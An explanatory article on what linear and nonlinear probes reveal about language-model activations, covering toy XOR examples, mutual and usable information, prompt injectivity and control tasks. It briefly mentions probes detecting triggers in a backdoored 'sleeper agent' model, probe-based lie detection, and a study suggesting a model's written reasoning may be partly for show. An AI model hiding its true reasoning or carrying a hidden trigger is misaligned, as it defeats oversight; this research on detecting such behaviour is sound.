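# When only a nonlinear probe can decode it, does the model actually know it?

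## What is a probe, and how can a nonlinear one succeed where a linear one fails?

A probe is a small classifier trained to read a property, such as a word's part of speech or whether a sentence is true, from a neural network's internal activations. The network stays fixed while the probe is trained. Most probes are linear, which means they compute a weighted sum of the activations. Nonlinear probes can combine activations in ways that a weighted sum can't. When a nonlinear probe succeeds where a linear one fails, the network may represent the property in a form that a linear probe can't read, or the probe may have computed the property from other information in the network. Anyone who wants to use probes to read a language model's beliefs or detect when it is lying needs to know which of these happened.

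*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) traces probing to 2015, when two groups trained classifiers on word embeddings (fixed vectors that stand for words) to predict grammatical and semantic properties. The name comes from *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016). Alain and Bengio attached a linear classifier to each layer of several image-recognition networks, and compared these probes to thermometers that measure temperature in many places at once without affecting it. In one network, ResNet-50, the probes' error fell almost steadily with depth, from 99% at the input to 31% near the output.

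### Activations, layers and the residual stream

A neural network processes its input in a series of layers, each of which turns one vector (a list of numbers) into another. The vector computed at a given layer is called an activation. Most language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and compute a separate vector at each token position. "The activation at layer 12 on the final token" therefore refers to one vector, often with several thousand entries.

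In a transformer this vector is a running total. Each layer contains an attention module, which moves information between token positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the vector at each position separately. Both add their output to what is already there. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the update as follows, leaving out a normalisation step:

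h_ℓ = h_{ℓ−1} + Attn_ℓ(h_{ℓ−1}) + MLP_ℓ(h′_ℓ)

Here h_{ℓ−1} is the vector that enters layer ℓ, and h′_ℓ is that vector after attention has added its output. Researchers call this running vector the residual stream. They usually attach probes to it because every layer reads from it and adds to it. It can also carry information left over from earlier processing that no later layer reads.

### How researchers train and score a probe

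The researcher collects inputs with known labels, such as statements marked true or false, runs each one through the network, and records the activation at a chosen layer and position. The researcher then fits the probe on some of these examples and scores it on the rest. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) uses a typical split, with 80% of the examples for fitting and 20% for the reported accuracy. Scoring on held-out examples matters because a probe with thousands of adjustable weights can memorise the examples it was trained on.

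A linear probe computes

s(h) = w·h + c

where w·h multiplies each entry of the activation by a weight and adds up the results, and c is a constant. Logistic regression, the usual choice, turns the score into a probability, 1/(1 + e^(−s)), and training adjusts w and c until the probabilities fit the labels. In geometric terms w is a direction, and the boundary between "yes" and "no" is a flat surface at right angles to it.

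An MLP probe with one hidden layer of k units computes

s(h) = q₁·ReLU(w₁·h + d₁) + … + q_k·ReLU(w_k·h + d_k) + c

where ReLU(z) is z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. Each hidden unit takes its own weighted sum and cuts it off at zero, and the probe then takes a weighted sum of the units. The cut-offs allow the boundary to bend. Other nonlinear probes multiply entries of the activation together (polynomial probes) or learn which token positions to weigh most heavily (attention-based probes).

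A probe's accuracy depends on where one puts the threshold between "yes" and "no". A common alternative that doesn't require choosing a threshold is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that the probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one, with ties counting as half. Random guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. Barez and colleagues describe a linear probe from safety research that reached an AUROC above 0.99 in separating triggered from ordinary inputs to a "sleeper agent", a model that researchers had trained to behave normally until a trigger appeared in its input.

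### A toy example

Suppose that an activation carries two yes-or-no facts, a and b, each coded as +1 or −1:

h = a·u + b·v + noise

The vectors u and v are fixed and point in different directions. The facts are independent of each other, each value is equally likely, and the noise is independent of both facts and symmetric around zero. The property to decode is whether a equals b, which is the complement of exclusive-or (XOR). For example, if a is a model's answer to a yes-or-no question and b is the correct answer, then a equals b when the model answered correctly.

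A linear probe can decode a alone using a w for which w·u is 1 and w·v is 0, and it can decode b in the same way. For the comparison of the two, let p = w·u and q = w·v. Without noise, the score is c + (p + q) or c − (p + q) when the facts agree, and c + (p − q) or c − (p − q) when they differ. In both cases the scores are distributed symmetrically around c, and symmetric noise preserves this. A random positive's score minus a random negative's score is therefore as likely to be above zero as below it, so the AUROC is exactly 0.5 for any w and c.

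Accuracy gives a more flattering picture. The table shows the scores without noise when p and q are both 1 and c is 0.

| a | b | a equals b? | w·h | ReLU(w·h) | ReLU(−w·h) | Sum of the two units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | yes | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| −1 | −1 | yes | −2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| +1 | −1 | no | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | +1 | no | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A linear probe with its threshold at 1 outputs "yes" only in the top row and is right in three of the four rows (75%). It cannot get all four right, because the positives and negatives have the same average score, so no threshold can separate them. Logistic regression may not find even this threshold. On balanced data, its loss is lowest when w is zero, so the probe gives every input a probability of 50%.

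The 75% ceiling appears in practice. The discussion thread *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features* discusses reports that language models represent the XOR of unrelated features linearly. One commenter tried to replicate this on another model and got above 90% accuracy for each of the two features but at most 75% for their XOR, depending on the layer. Another pointed out that a probe can get about 75% by computing "a or b". Accuracy near 75% is therefore not evidence that the network has computed the XOR.

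Two ReLU units can compute |a + b|, the last column of the table, which is 2 when the facts agree and 0 when they differ. A threshold at 1 then separates the cases perfectly, provided the noise along w stays smaller than 1. *Logical Activation Functions* (2021) credits Minsky and Papert (1969) with the criticism that a single-layer neural network cannot solve XOR. The paper also cautions that the hidden-layer solution joins two separate regions into one stripe, which may not give correct answers outside the range of the training data.

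In this example, the network represents a and b, each along its own direction, but it is less clear whether it also represents their relation. The relation follows from a and b, so in the information-theoretic sense the activation contains it, but the probe computed the comparison. The network might compute it later, since its own MLPs contain nonlinear units much like the probe's, or it might never do so. The activation at this layer, and the MLP probe's success on it, would be the same in both cases.

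### Three ways for the gap to arise

A real but very small transformer behaves much like the toy example. In *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen*, Gray (2026) trained a two-layer model to predict a row of binary cells, where each cell's next value is the XOR of its own value and its two neighbours' values. After the first layer, linear probes could partly decode the neighbours' values but decoded the XOR only at chance. After the second layer, a linear probe decoded the XOR with 98.4% accuracy. So after the first layer, the model had information about the inputs but had not yet combined it into the XOR. An MLP probe placed there could combine whatever information was available and decode the XOR a layer before the transformer had computed it.

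A puzzle from BlueDot, an organisation that runs courses in AI safety, produces the same pattern of probe scores for a different reason. Its network is a small classifier that detects eight properties of a short text, each with accuracy above 95%. The walkthrough *One axis and two features* compares probes on the activations after the network's second layer. For seven properties, the linear and MLP probes both have an AUROC of about 0.99 or higher. For the eighth, whether the text mentions a country, the linear probe scores 0.487 and the MLP probe scores 0.987.

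The walkthrough checks whether a hidden comparison of two other properties could explain this. Across 63 combinations by XOR, AND and OR, the best match with the country label is 51.2%. The network instead stores "country" on the axis it uses for "food". One side of the axis means food and the other means no food, while a position close to zero means that the text mentions a country. The square of the position on this axis predicts the country label with an AUROC of 0.976. The information belongs to the network in a stronger sense than in the toy example, because the later layers have to recover it to produce the country output.

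A linear probe may also fail because features are crowded together. In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) distinguish two properties that are often conflated. Features are linearly represented if the activation is a sum of feature vectors, each scaled by its feature's value. They are linearly accessible if a weighted sum of the activation's entries can recover each value. When a network stores more features in an activation than the activation has dimensions, the feature vectors overlap, and each weighted sum picks up interference from other active features.

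Suppose there are m possible features and at most k are active at once. Classical results show that a nonlinear decoder, which searches for a sparse set of features that add up to the activation, needs on the order of k·log(m/k) dimensions. Garg and colleagues prove that linear decoding needs at least on the order of (k²/log k)·log(m/k). If an activation's number of dimensions lies between these bounds, linear probes cannot read all the features accurately, even though each is present as a direction. Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) likewise conclude in *Stop Probing, Start Coding* that recovering crowded features takes nonlinear inference.

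Large gaps between linear and nonlinear probes are far from universal. *Anticipating Errors Before Generation* (2026) compares how well the two decode information about students' misconceptions from frozen language models. On a dataset of 565 examples, the MLP probe did slightly worse than the linear one in 11 of 12 comparisons. On a dataset of 15,384 examples, it did better in all 12, by at most 0.032 on a scale from 0 to 1. The reversal suggests that the gap between probes depends partly on how much data they had, and not only on the network. In *When VLMs Destroy What They Know* (2026), an MLP also did worse than logistic regression on simple word-count vectors.

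### Decodable, accessible, used, known

A successful probe may seem to support any of four claims, and they differ in strength.

The weakest claim is that the property is decodable, meaning that some trained probe can recover it from the activations on held-out examples. Probe accuracy directly measures only this, and researchers still need controls such as selectivity, which compares the probe's accuracy with its accuracy on random labels. Alain and Bengio illustrate how little decodability can mean with a photograph of a lion printed beside a hexadecimal dump of raw image data. The dump contains more information, but only the photograph would let a person recognize the danger in time to escape.

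A property is accessible if the parts of the model after the probed layer can recover it. Success with a linear probe is fair evidence of this, because a neuron in the next layer also starts by taking a weighted sum of the probed layer's activations. Failure with a linear probe is much weaker evidence that the property is inaccessible, because later layers may rely on a nonlinear code, as they do with the country axis. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) discusses Othello-GPT, a transformer trained on board-game moves, whose board state a linear probe can read, and warns that such cases do not rule out nonlinear codes that later processing relies on.

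A model uses a property if changing the property's encoded value changes the model's later computation or output in the way the new value predicts. Probing alone cannot show this because, as Belinkov observes, researchers train the probe separately from the model, and its score doesn't measure whether the model uses the property in its predictions. A failed probe is also poor evidence that a model cannot arrive at an answer. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) reports experiments with function vectors, which make a model perform a task when researchers add them to its activations. In five cases this steering produced the right answer 46% to 90% of the time, although none of three decoders, one of them an MLP probe, could recover the answer from the activations.

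The strongest claim is that the model knows the property, meaning that the encoded information is something like a belief that guides what the model says and does across many situations. People usually want to make this claim, but there is no standard way to measure whether it is true.

It is easy to move from the claim that a probe can decode something to the claim that the model knows or believes it. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes a classifier that told true statements from false ones with 94% accuracy, using activations from layer 12 of the language model Llama-3-8B, and concludes that the model "is determining the truth of a statement" by its middle layers. That may be right, but the accuracy alone shows only that truth is decodable there. *Reasoning Theater* (2026), whose subtitle refers to "model beliefs", reports that probes could predict the reasoning model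 DeepSeek-R1's final answer to multiple-choice questions well before its written reasoning began. The model may have already settled on that answer, which would make its written reasoning partly for show. But the probe may instead have picked up cues in the question that tend to lead the model to one answer, in which case the model did not yet have a belief.

In the toy example, a was the model's answer, b was the correct answer, and the MLP probe identified wrong answers without error. Such a probe is enough for someone who only wants to catch wrong answers, but it doesn't show that the model lied. Lying also requires that the model believed b was correct when it answered a. The probe would score just as well on a model that held both values in its activations but never compared them.

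## Why can a powerful probe decode things the model has not worked out?

If a network's activation keeps enough information to distinguish its prompt from all others, then anything that follows from the prompt also follows from the activation. A flexible enough probe can then draw conclusions that the network never drew. How much the probe's success reveals about the network therefore depends on what the probe could have worked out by itself.

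### Processing cannot add information

Let S be the prompt, X the activation at some layer, and Y the property to decode. The entropy H(Y) measures, in bits, the uncertainty of someone who knows only how often each value of Y occurs. For a yes-or-no property with equally likely values it is 1 bit. H(Y|X) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who sees the activation and reasons about it perfectly. The difference between the two is the mutual information:

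I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X)

Anyone who has the prompt and the weights can run the network and obtain the activation. Whatever a perfect reasoner could infer about Y from the activation, the same reasoner could therefore infer from the prompt. This is the data processing inequality:

I(X;Y) ≤ I(S;Y)

It holds at every layer. A network can lose information about a property as it processes a prompt, but it cannot create any.

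Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, used this framework to attack a common piece of advice. Many researchers preferred simple probes because a complex probe might learn the task by itself. Pimentel and colleagues treat probing as an attempt to estimate I(X;Y), and every probe gives a lower bound on that quantity. If H_q(Y|X) is the average loss (cross-entropy) of a probe q, then

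I(X;Y) ≥ H(Y) − H_q(Y|X)

because no probe can have a lower expected loss than a perfect reasoner. The probe with the lowest loss gives the tightest bound, so on this view researchers should choose the best-performing probe, however complex it is. Whether that probe found structure in the activations or merely learned the task is, for Pimentel and colleagues, a false dichotomy, since mutual information is the same either way.

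Suppose that no two sentences produce the same activations. Then some function recovers the sentence from its activations, and applying the data processing inequality to that function gives I(S;Y) ≤ I(X;Y). Combined with the earlier inequality, this means the activations hold exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence does. Researchers know this before they train any probe. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that a perfect probe "provides insights about language and not about the actual representations".

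Real probes fall short of this ideal. Pimentel and colleagues trained MLP probes to label parts of speech in eleven languages. They trained one set on activations from BERT, a language model that gives each word a vector depending on its sentence, and another on fastText vectors, which are the same wherever a word appears. Because a BERT activation identifies its word, it cannot contain less information than the word's fastText vector. Yet the probes extracted more information from BERT in only five languages. In Turkish, the probe had 0.36 bits of uncertainty left with BERT and 0.23 with fastText. Pimentel and colleagues attribute such reversals to limited training data, and they call for a rigorous measure of how easily a probe can extract information, which mutual information does not capture.

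### Different prompts leave different activations

The argument rests on the assumption that activations are unique. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible*, prove a version of it for decoder-only transformers, in which each position receives information only from itself and earlier tokens. Most current language models are of this type. Write r(s) for the final activation at the last token of a prompt s. The theorem states that, with probability one,

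if s ≠ s′, then r(s) ≠ r(s′)

for all prompts up to the model's maximum length. A function with this property is called injective. The theorem requires a finite vocabulary, starting weights drawn at random from a continuous distribution, and a finite number of gradient-descent steps with step sizes between 0 and 1. The network's components must also be real-analytic, a strong form of smoothness that covers the common GELU activation function but not ReLU.

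The proof takes two different prompts and considers the squared distance between their activations, which is a real-analytic function of the weights. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume. Nikolaou and colleagues construct weights for which the distance is above zero, so it is not zero everywhere. Random starting weights therefore give the two prompts different activations with probability one. Training preserves this because gradient descent almost never maps a region of weights with volume to a set with none.

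*Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (von Strauss, 2025) extends the result to individual layers. At each layer, either some pair of prompts shares a last-token activation whatever the weights are, or almost all weights give every pair different activations. The first case occurs before the first attention module, where the last-token activation depends only on the last token and its position, so a probe there cannot recover the rest of the prompt. Von Strauss also notes that the guarantee for training does not cover practices such as clipping gradients or updating weights in low precision.

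Experiments on trained models agree with the theorem. Nikolaou and colleagues compared about 5 billion pairs of prompts and found no two with the same last-token activation, even in models with weights rounded to 4 bits. Von Strauss found no such collisions with activations at full precision or rounded to 8 bits, but found a small number when they were rounded to 4 bits.

Nikolaou and colleagues also built an algorithm, SIPIT, that reconstructs a prompt from the activations at one layer. Starting at the first position, it runs tokens through the network until one reproduces the recorded activation, then keeps that token and moves to the next position. It uses gradients to decide which tokens to try first. On 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, SIPIT recovered every token from GPT-2 Small's activations, taking an average of 28 seconds per prompt. Trying tokens in random order also worked but took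 about 3,890 seconds. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (Słowikowski and Majewski, 2026) used a different search method and recovered 66.9% of 10-token prompts exactly, or 97.5% with a larger search budget.

Both methods use the activation at every position, while a probe often reads only one. They also run the network repeatedly, which an ordinary probe cannot do. Nikolaou and colleagues leave open how to recover a prompt efficiently from its last activation alone.

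The theorem still has a sweeping consequence for probes. Let g be any function of the prompt, such as its number of vowels or whether it contains a valid proof. Since every prompt has its own activation, one can define a decoder D by

D(r(s)) = g(s)

and D is correct on every prompt. Any function of the prompt is therefore decodable in principle. The theorem doesn't guarantee that D is simple or that a probe could learn it from a realistic number of examples. D might be no better than a table with one entry for each possible prompt. It might also have to exploit tiny differences: in the first layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the closest two prompts that Nikolaou and colleagues found were 0.001 apart. And because the theorem holds for random starting weights as well as trained ones, the existence of a decoder does not even distinguish a trained network from an untrained one.

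### The factoring example

Suppose a prompt contains a number N that is the product of two primes, p and q. For example, N might be 8,633, which is 89 × 97. The property to decode is the pair of factors.

Suppose also that N is equally likely to be any product of two different primes from a list of 1,000 primes. There are 499,500 such products, so the pair of factors has an entropy of log₂(499,500), or about 18.9 bits. Each number has only one prime factorisation, so N determines the pair. If different prompts have different activations, the activation determines N. The mutual information between the activation and the factors is therefore also about 18.9 bits, whether the network has factored N, has only copied its digits, or has random weights.

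Now suppose a probe names the factors of numbers that were not in its training data. If the activation holds only the digits of N, the probe did the factoring. This is quite possible with primes this small, because a large enough probe could check whether N is divisible by each prime on the list.

With very large primes, by contrast, a small MLP probe that read off the factors of their product would show that the network had done the hard part of the factoring. No published method lets an ordinary computer factor the product of two random 1,024-bit primes in a practical amount of time, so the probe could not have found the factors from the digits alone. The harder a property is for the probe to compute from the raw prompt, the more we can learn about the network from the probe's success. Mutual information misses this because it puts no limit on the computation used to decode the property.

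### Information that a limited reader can use

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, replace the perfect reasoner with a limited one. They begin with a family V of predictors, such as all logistic regressions or all MLPs of a given size. Each predictor f in V takes a value x and returns a probability distribution f[x] over the values of Y. The remaining uncertainty is the lowest average loss that any member of the family can reach:

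H_V(Y|X) = inf over f in V of E[−log f[x](y)]

Here E is the average over examples, and "inf" is the lowest value that members of V can reach or approach. H_V(Y) is the same quantity for predictors that receive an empty input. The usable information, or V-information, is the difference:

I_V(X→Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X)

Xu and colleagues require that a reader in V can always ignore its input, so V-information is never negative. If V contains every possible function, V-information equals mutual information. If V contains only linear regressions with a fixed amount of noise, V-information reduces to R² times the variance of Y. A linear probe and an MLP probe on the same activation therefore estimate different quantities, so both estimates can be right.

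Unlike mutual information, V-information can rise as a network processes its input. The toy example from the previous section shows how this can happen when Y is whether the facts a and b agree. Suppose there is no noise and the network's next MLP computes |a + b| and adds it to the residual stream along a new direction. The table gives the information about Y in bits.

| Reader | Before the MLP | After the MLP |
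|---|---|---|
| Perfect reasoner | 1 | 1 |
| Probe with two ReLU units | 1 | 1 |
| Logistic regression | 0 | 1 |

The mutual information stays at 1 bit because a and b determined the answer all along. For logistic regression, the best prediction goes from 50% on every input to near certainty. Only the bottom row reflects the network's work, and someone who used only the MLP probe would see no change.

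Xu and colleagues illustrate the same point with encryption. If the public key is known, an RSA-encrypted message and its plain text each determine the other, so both have the same mutual information with any label, such as the message's topic. But a reader limited to ordinary language processing gets almost nothing from the encrypted text and a great deal from the plain text, so decryption increases the usable information. Usable information can also differ by direction, because it is easy to predict N from its prime factors p and q but hard to predict the factors from N.

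Processing can increase V-information, which Xu and colleagues describe as a violation of the data processing inequality. *Data Checklist* (2024) explains more carefully that processing creates no new information and only makes existing information more usable, so the inequality stands. The disagreement is largely about wording, since the inequality applies to mutual information and not to V-information. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) take the dependence on the reader further. They prove that the output of a cryptographic random-number generator looks almost completely random to any reader with a realistic amount of computing time, even though a short seed fully determines it. A reader with unlimited time can predict the same output.

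Limited data also restricts what a reader can extract. Xu and colleagues bound the error in estimating V-information from a sample, and the bound is looser for more complex families and tighter for larger samples. *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (Pimentel and Cotterell, 2021) includes the amount of data in its definition of information, which measures how much a reader with no prior knowledge of the task can extract after seeing a given number of examples. This quantity can be negative. With very little data, readers that used BERT's activations overfitted and predicted worse than readers that used only the overall frequency of each label. As the amount of data grows without limit, the measure approaches V-information under some technical conditions.

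The theory of V-information makes the worry about powerful probes precise. An MLP probe's success shows that the activation contains information that MLPs of that size can use when trained on that many examples. But the theory works for any family V of probes, and it doesn't determine which family matters for a claim about the model.

### Matching the probe to the part that reads the activation

One natural candidate for V is the set of functions that the model's next component could compute. *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2022) proposes that a probe meant to measure how much information a component could extract should have the same architecture as that component. Under this principle, the probe should be linear if the component is a final linear layer, and nonlinear if it is an attention head or an MLP.

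Pimentel and colleagues apply the principle to attention heads and grammar. An attention head decides how strongly each position in a sentence should draw on each other position. It multiplies the activations r_i and r_j at two positions by two matrices, K and Q, and compares the results:

α_ij = (K r_i)·(Q r_j)

An attention head turns its scores for pairs of words into positive weights that sum to one. The attentional probe has the same form, but researchers train its matrices K and Q from scratch. It predicts a sentence's syntax tree, which links each word to the word it depends on. The probe gives each possible tree a score by multiplying the attention weights along its links, then divides by the total for all possible trees to get a probability. An algorithm based on the matrix–tree theorem computes this total without listing the trees.

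The researchers ran the probe on BERT and two related models, RoBERTa and ALBERT. To set a ceiling, they used a deep neural network to estimate the full mutual information between an English sentence and its tree, which averaged 31.2 bits.

| Model | Most informative layer | Bits the attentional probe extracts | Share of the 31.2 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 7 | 28.0 | 90% |
| ALBERT | 7 | 27.7 | 89% |
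| RoBERTa | 9 | 25.5 | 82% |

A more restricted probe that required K and Q to be identical extracted at most 23 bits, so it underestimated what an attention head could do. The high shares did not appear in an untrained transformer with BERT's architecture, although by the injectivity argument its activations should also determine the sentence. Training had changed how usable the information was for something with the structure of an attention head.

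These results show only that the model could extract the information. When Pimentel and colleagues computed trees from BERT's attention weights, no head produced weights that closely resembled a syntax tree, though different heads might handle different grammatical relations. Pimentel and colleagues say their method does not answer how much information a model actually extracts, which they consider the more interesting question. The probe gives an upper bound on that amount, and they do not know how tight it is. Testing whether a model uses the information requires interventions that change the activation.

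The principle partly justifies using MLP probes. An MLP probe with one hidden layer has much the same form as a transformer's MLP module, provided that its hidden layer is no wider than the module's. If the probe can decode a property, the next module could have computed that property with suitable weights, though its actual weights may do something else. The principle does not justify using a probe with many layers to support a claim about a single module.

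Limiting only the number of layers is not enough, however, because an MLP with one hidden layer can represent any function on a bounded region if it has enough units, as Pimentel and colleagues pointed out in 2020. The width of the hidden layer and the amount of training data matter too. Even a probe that matches the next module perfectly can compare a with b in the toy example, because the comparison takes only two units. The principle therefore rules out a probe that factors enormous numbers but still allows one that combines a few facts the network has left separate.

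### Facts that the prompt does not contain

In the examples so far, a reader could work out the property from the prompt alone. Much of what people hope to read from a language model can't be worked out that way. Suppose a prompt asks for the birth year of an obscure botanist. The year can't be computed from the words of the question, so a model that has the answer must have stored it in its weights during training.

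Mutual information does not distinguish an activation that encodes only the question from one that also encodes the answer. It measures what a reader could infer if they already knew how questions and answers are related in the world, including every botanist's birth year. Such a reader could get the answer from the question alone, or from an untrained network's activation, because that activation still encodes the question.

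A trained probe contains only information from its training examples. For an activation with 4,096 entries, an MLP probe with 250 hidden units has about a million adjustable weights. It could memorise many birth years from its training set, but those years would not help it with botanists outside that set. If the probe is accurate on those botanists, and the wording of the prompts gives no clues, the information must have come from the model.

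A probe can learn a general procedure for factoring from some numbers and apply it to others. Arbitrary facts have no such procedure, because learning one person's birth year doesn't reveal another's. The objection to powerful probes is therefore strongest for properties that can be computed from the prompt, and much weaker for stored facts. *Detecting LLM Hallucination Through Layer-wise Information Deficiency* (2024) makes the related observation that usable information differs from the classical measures partly because networks use prior knowledge stored in their weights.

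This argument does not depend on the probe's size. A much larger probe trained from random weights would contain no more information about people outside its training set. If the probe started from a pretrained language model, it might already contain the facts, and the argument would fail.

But few real facts are completely arbitrary. A person's name is a clue to their nationality, and some first names were common only in certain decades. A probe can learn such regularities and apply them to people who were not in its training data. Researchers can check for this by training the same probe on the words of the prompt alone. Only accuracy beyond that baseline is evidence of the model's stored knowledge.

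A probe may also infer one fact from others. Suppose a model's weights store that a footballer played for several clubs in Brazil and gave interviews in Portuguese, but the model has never combined these facts to infer the player's nationality. A probe that has learned how such facts relate to nationality can make that inference itself.

The same problem arises with true-or-false labels, which matters for detecting lies. Given the false statement "The capital of Australia is Sydney", a model might recall "Canberra" when it reads the first words, and then hold both the recalled city and the stated one in its activations. Checking whether the two match is much like the comparison in the toy example, and an MLP probe could do it itself. If the model encodes recalled and stated cities in a consistent way, the probe could do this even for countries it was never trained on. The probe's success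 would be good evidence that the model had recalled the correct capital, but would not show that the model had worked out that the statement was false.

### Comparing layers

A network builds up its results over many layers, so we can look for the layer where a property becomes linearly decodable. Suppose an MLP probe decodes a property at layer 5, where a linear probe fails, and a linear probe succeeds at layer 9. Layer 5 already contained the information needed to compute the property, and the network probably computed it between layers 5 and 9. In Gray's two-layer transformer, for example, the XOR became linearly decodable only after the second layer.

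Researchers already use linear probes to follow computations in this way. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) trains a separate linear probe at each layer of a language model doing addition, and uses the layers where accuracy approaches 100% to infer the order in which carries and result digits appear. *The Kinetics of Reasoning* (2025) trains one set of probes for the facts a question requires and another for its final answer, which separates retrieval from reasoning. Adding an MLP probe at each layer would help researchers estimate when the information needed for each step became available.

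A later linear success is weaker evidence than it may seem, because a network can make a property linearly decodable by accident. Take the toy example again and add one ReLU unit with arbitrary weights, say ReLU(2a + b). Its output is 3 when both facts are +1, 1 when only a is +1, and 0 otherwise. Those four values fit the formula

ReLU(2a + b) = 1 + a + b/2 + ab/2

where the product ab is +1 when the facts agree and −1 when they differ. Rearranging gives

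ab = 2·ReLU(2a + b) − 2 − 2a − b

The residual stream still carries a and b, so a linear probe that reads them together with the new unit can decode their agreement perfectly. The unit wasn't designed to compare anything, and most other random weights would work too. Without noise, an untrained MLP can therefore pass the layer test. The network has computed something that contains the comparison, but that doesn't mean it has a use for it. This effect may also help explain reports that language models linearly represent XORs of unrelated features.

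*Represented Is Not Computed* (2026) documents a similar problem. It uses linear probes to look for the intermediate quantities that a transformer would need if it followed a particular algorithm. One quantity was perfectly decodable (R² = 1.00) at layer 0, and several were substantially decodable before any training. The improvement over the untrained network peaked at layer 6 for quantities resembling quotients and at layer 9 for the answer. The layer test is more convincing when it uses this improvement instead of raw accuracy.

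The network may have computed the property at another token position, perhaps many layers earlier, and then used attention to copy the result to the position under study. A linear probe at that position would succeed only after the copy. Probing several positions can reveal whether this happened.

The opposite outcome, in which an MLP probe succeeds early and no linear probe ever does, has more than one explanation. In BlueDot's small classifier, the network stored "country" in a nonlinear form that its later layers had to read. *When VLMs Destroy What They Know* describes a case that looks different. It probes the text encoder of CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, for spatial relations such as one object being to the left of another. At layer 2, an MLP probe scored 0.214 on the paper's measure of spatial information, higher than the linear probe, but this advantage was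 gone by layer 10. Given only counts of the words in each caption, the same MLP scored 0.218 and a linear probe scored 0.359, which was higher than either probe scored at any layer. The MLP's early success could therefore be matched using word counts alone, and the paper concludes that later layers lost the relation rather than storing it in a nonlinear form.

Usable information can also peak in the middle of a network and then decline. *Exploiting Contextual Knowledge in LLMs through V-usable Information based Layer Enhancement* (2025) reports that the Llama models it tested generally had more usable information about the context in their intermediate layers than in their final one. When a linear probe fails at the last layer, one a few layers earlier may succeed, so the test requires linear probes at every layer after the one where the MLP first succeeds.

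## Which controls show whether the probe learned the task by itself?

A probe learns from labelled examples, so some of its accuracy may come from its own training rather than from what the network computed. To find out how much, researchers train the same probe on labels the network cannot have learned, or remove part of the network's contribution and check how far the accuracy falls.

### Random labels for words

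Hewitt and Liang introduced the best-known control in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). Their main example is part-of-speech tagging, in which a probe reads the activation at a word and assigns one of 45 tags, such as "singular noun". For the control task, they draw a random tag for each distinct word and use it wherever that word occurs. If they draw the past-tense verb tag for "dog", then "dog" has that label in every sentence.

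Nothing about English predicts these tags, so the probe has to identify the word from the activation and map it to a memorised tag. Because words recur, a tag memorised from the training sentences is also correct in the held-out ones. The highest score we can expect is therefore the share of held-out words that also occurred in training, plus whatever the probe guesses correctly by chance on the rest.

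Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. Hewitt and Liang measured it on the first layer of ELMo, a recurrent language model that reads each sentence in both directions.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| MLP, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| The same MLP with dropout | 97.5% | 93.4% | 4.1 |
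| MLP, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

Replacing the linear probe with the large MLP raises accuracy by 0.1 points on the real tags and 21.6 points on the random ones. The MLP's extra flexibility mostly lets it memorise, so its slightly higher accuracy on the real tags is poor evidence that ELMo encodes parts of speech nonlinearly.

Flexibility seemed to matter more on a harder task, finding the word that each word depends on. An MLP probe reached 92.3%, compared with 89.0% for a bilinear probe, the counterpart of a linear probe for pairs of words. But the MLP scored 93.0% on the control task, so its selectivity was negative. After Hewitt and Liang tuned both probes for selectivity, the MLP reached 90.5% and the bilinear probe 91.0%. An MLP with two hidden layers still scored slightly higher, at 92.8%. Hewitt and Liang conclude that some information about syntax may not be available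 to a bilinear probe.

Shrinking the hidden layer was the most reliable way to make MLP probes selective. Training on 400 or 4,000 sentences instead of 39,832 also worked for tagging, though it reduced accuracy on the dependency task. Weight decay, which penalises large weights, helped at some strengths, but those were hard to predict. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, was the most popular regulariser for probes at the time but did not consistently help. Early stopping made little difference to tagging. Regularisers are usually meant to narrow the gap between training and test accuracy, but a probe that memorises words shows hardly any gap when the test sentences contain the same words.

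Selectivity can also change how two networks compare. Hewitt and Liang passed ELMo's trained word vectors through an untrained recurrent network. An MLP probe reached 97.1% accuracy on that network's output and 97.0% on ELMo's second layer. Judged by accuracy, ELMo's second layer adds nothing, but its selectivity was 8.8, compared with 1.6 for the untrained network. This suggests that the probe on the untrained network relied more on recognising individual words.

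### Objections to control tasks

Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, question the assumption that only the probe can be responsible for success on random labels. They ran the tagging control on GPT-2 and on a copy with random weights. With the same MLP probe and random tags, accuracy was 69.6% for GPT-2 and 45.7% for the copy, so control accuracy also depends on the activations. The control is still useful, but selectivity describes a probe together with a set of activations, so researchers need to rerun the control for each layer and network.

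Li and colleagues also tested prompting, which trains a prefix, a set of vectors placed before the text, so that GPT-2 itself outputs the tag. Prompting looks worse than the MLP probe on the control task, where its selectivity was 19.8 compared with 24.4. But it looks better on the untrained network, where it reached only 13.1% accuracy on real tags, compared with 47.9% for the MLP probe. Always guessing the most common tag gives 12.6%. The two controls seem to measure different things, so a study that reports only one may give a misleading picture.

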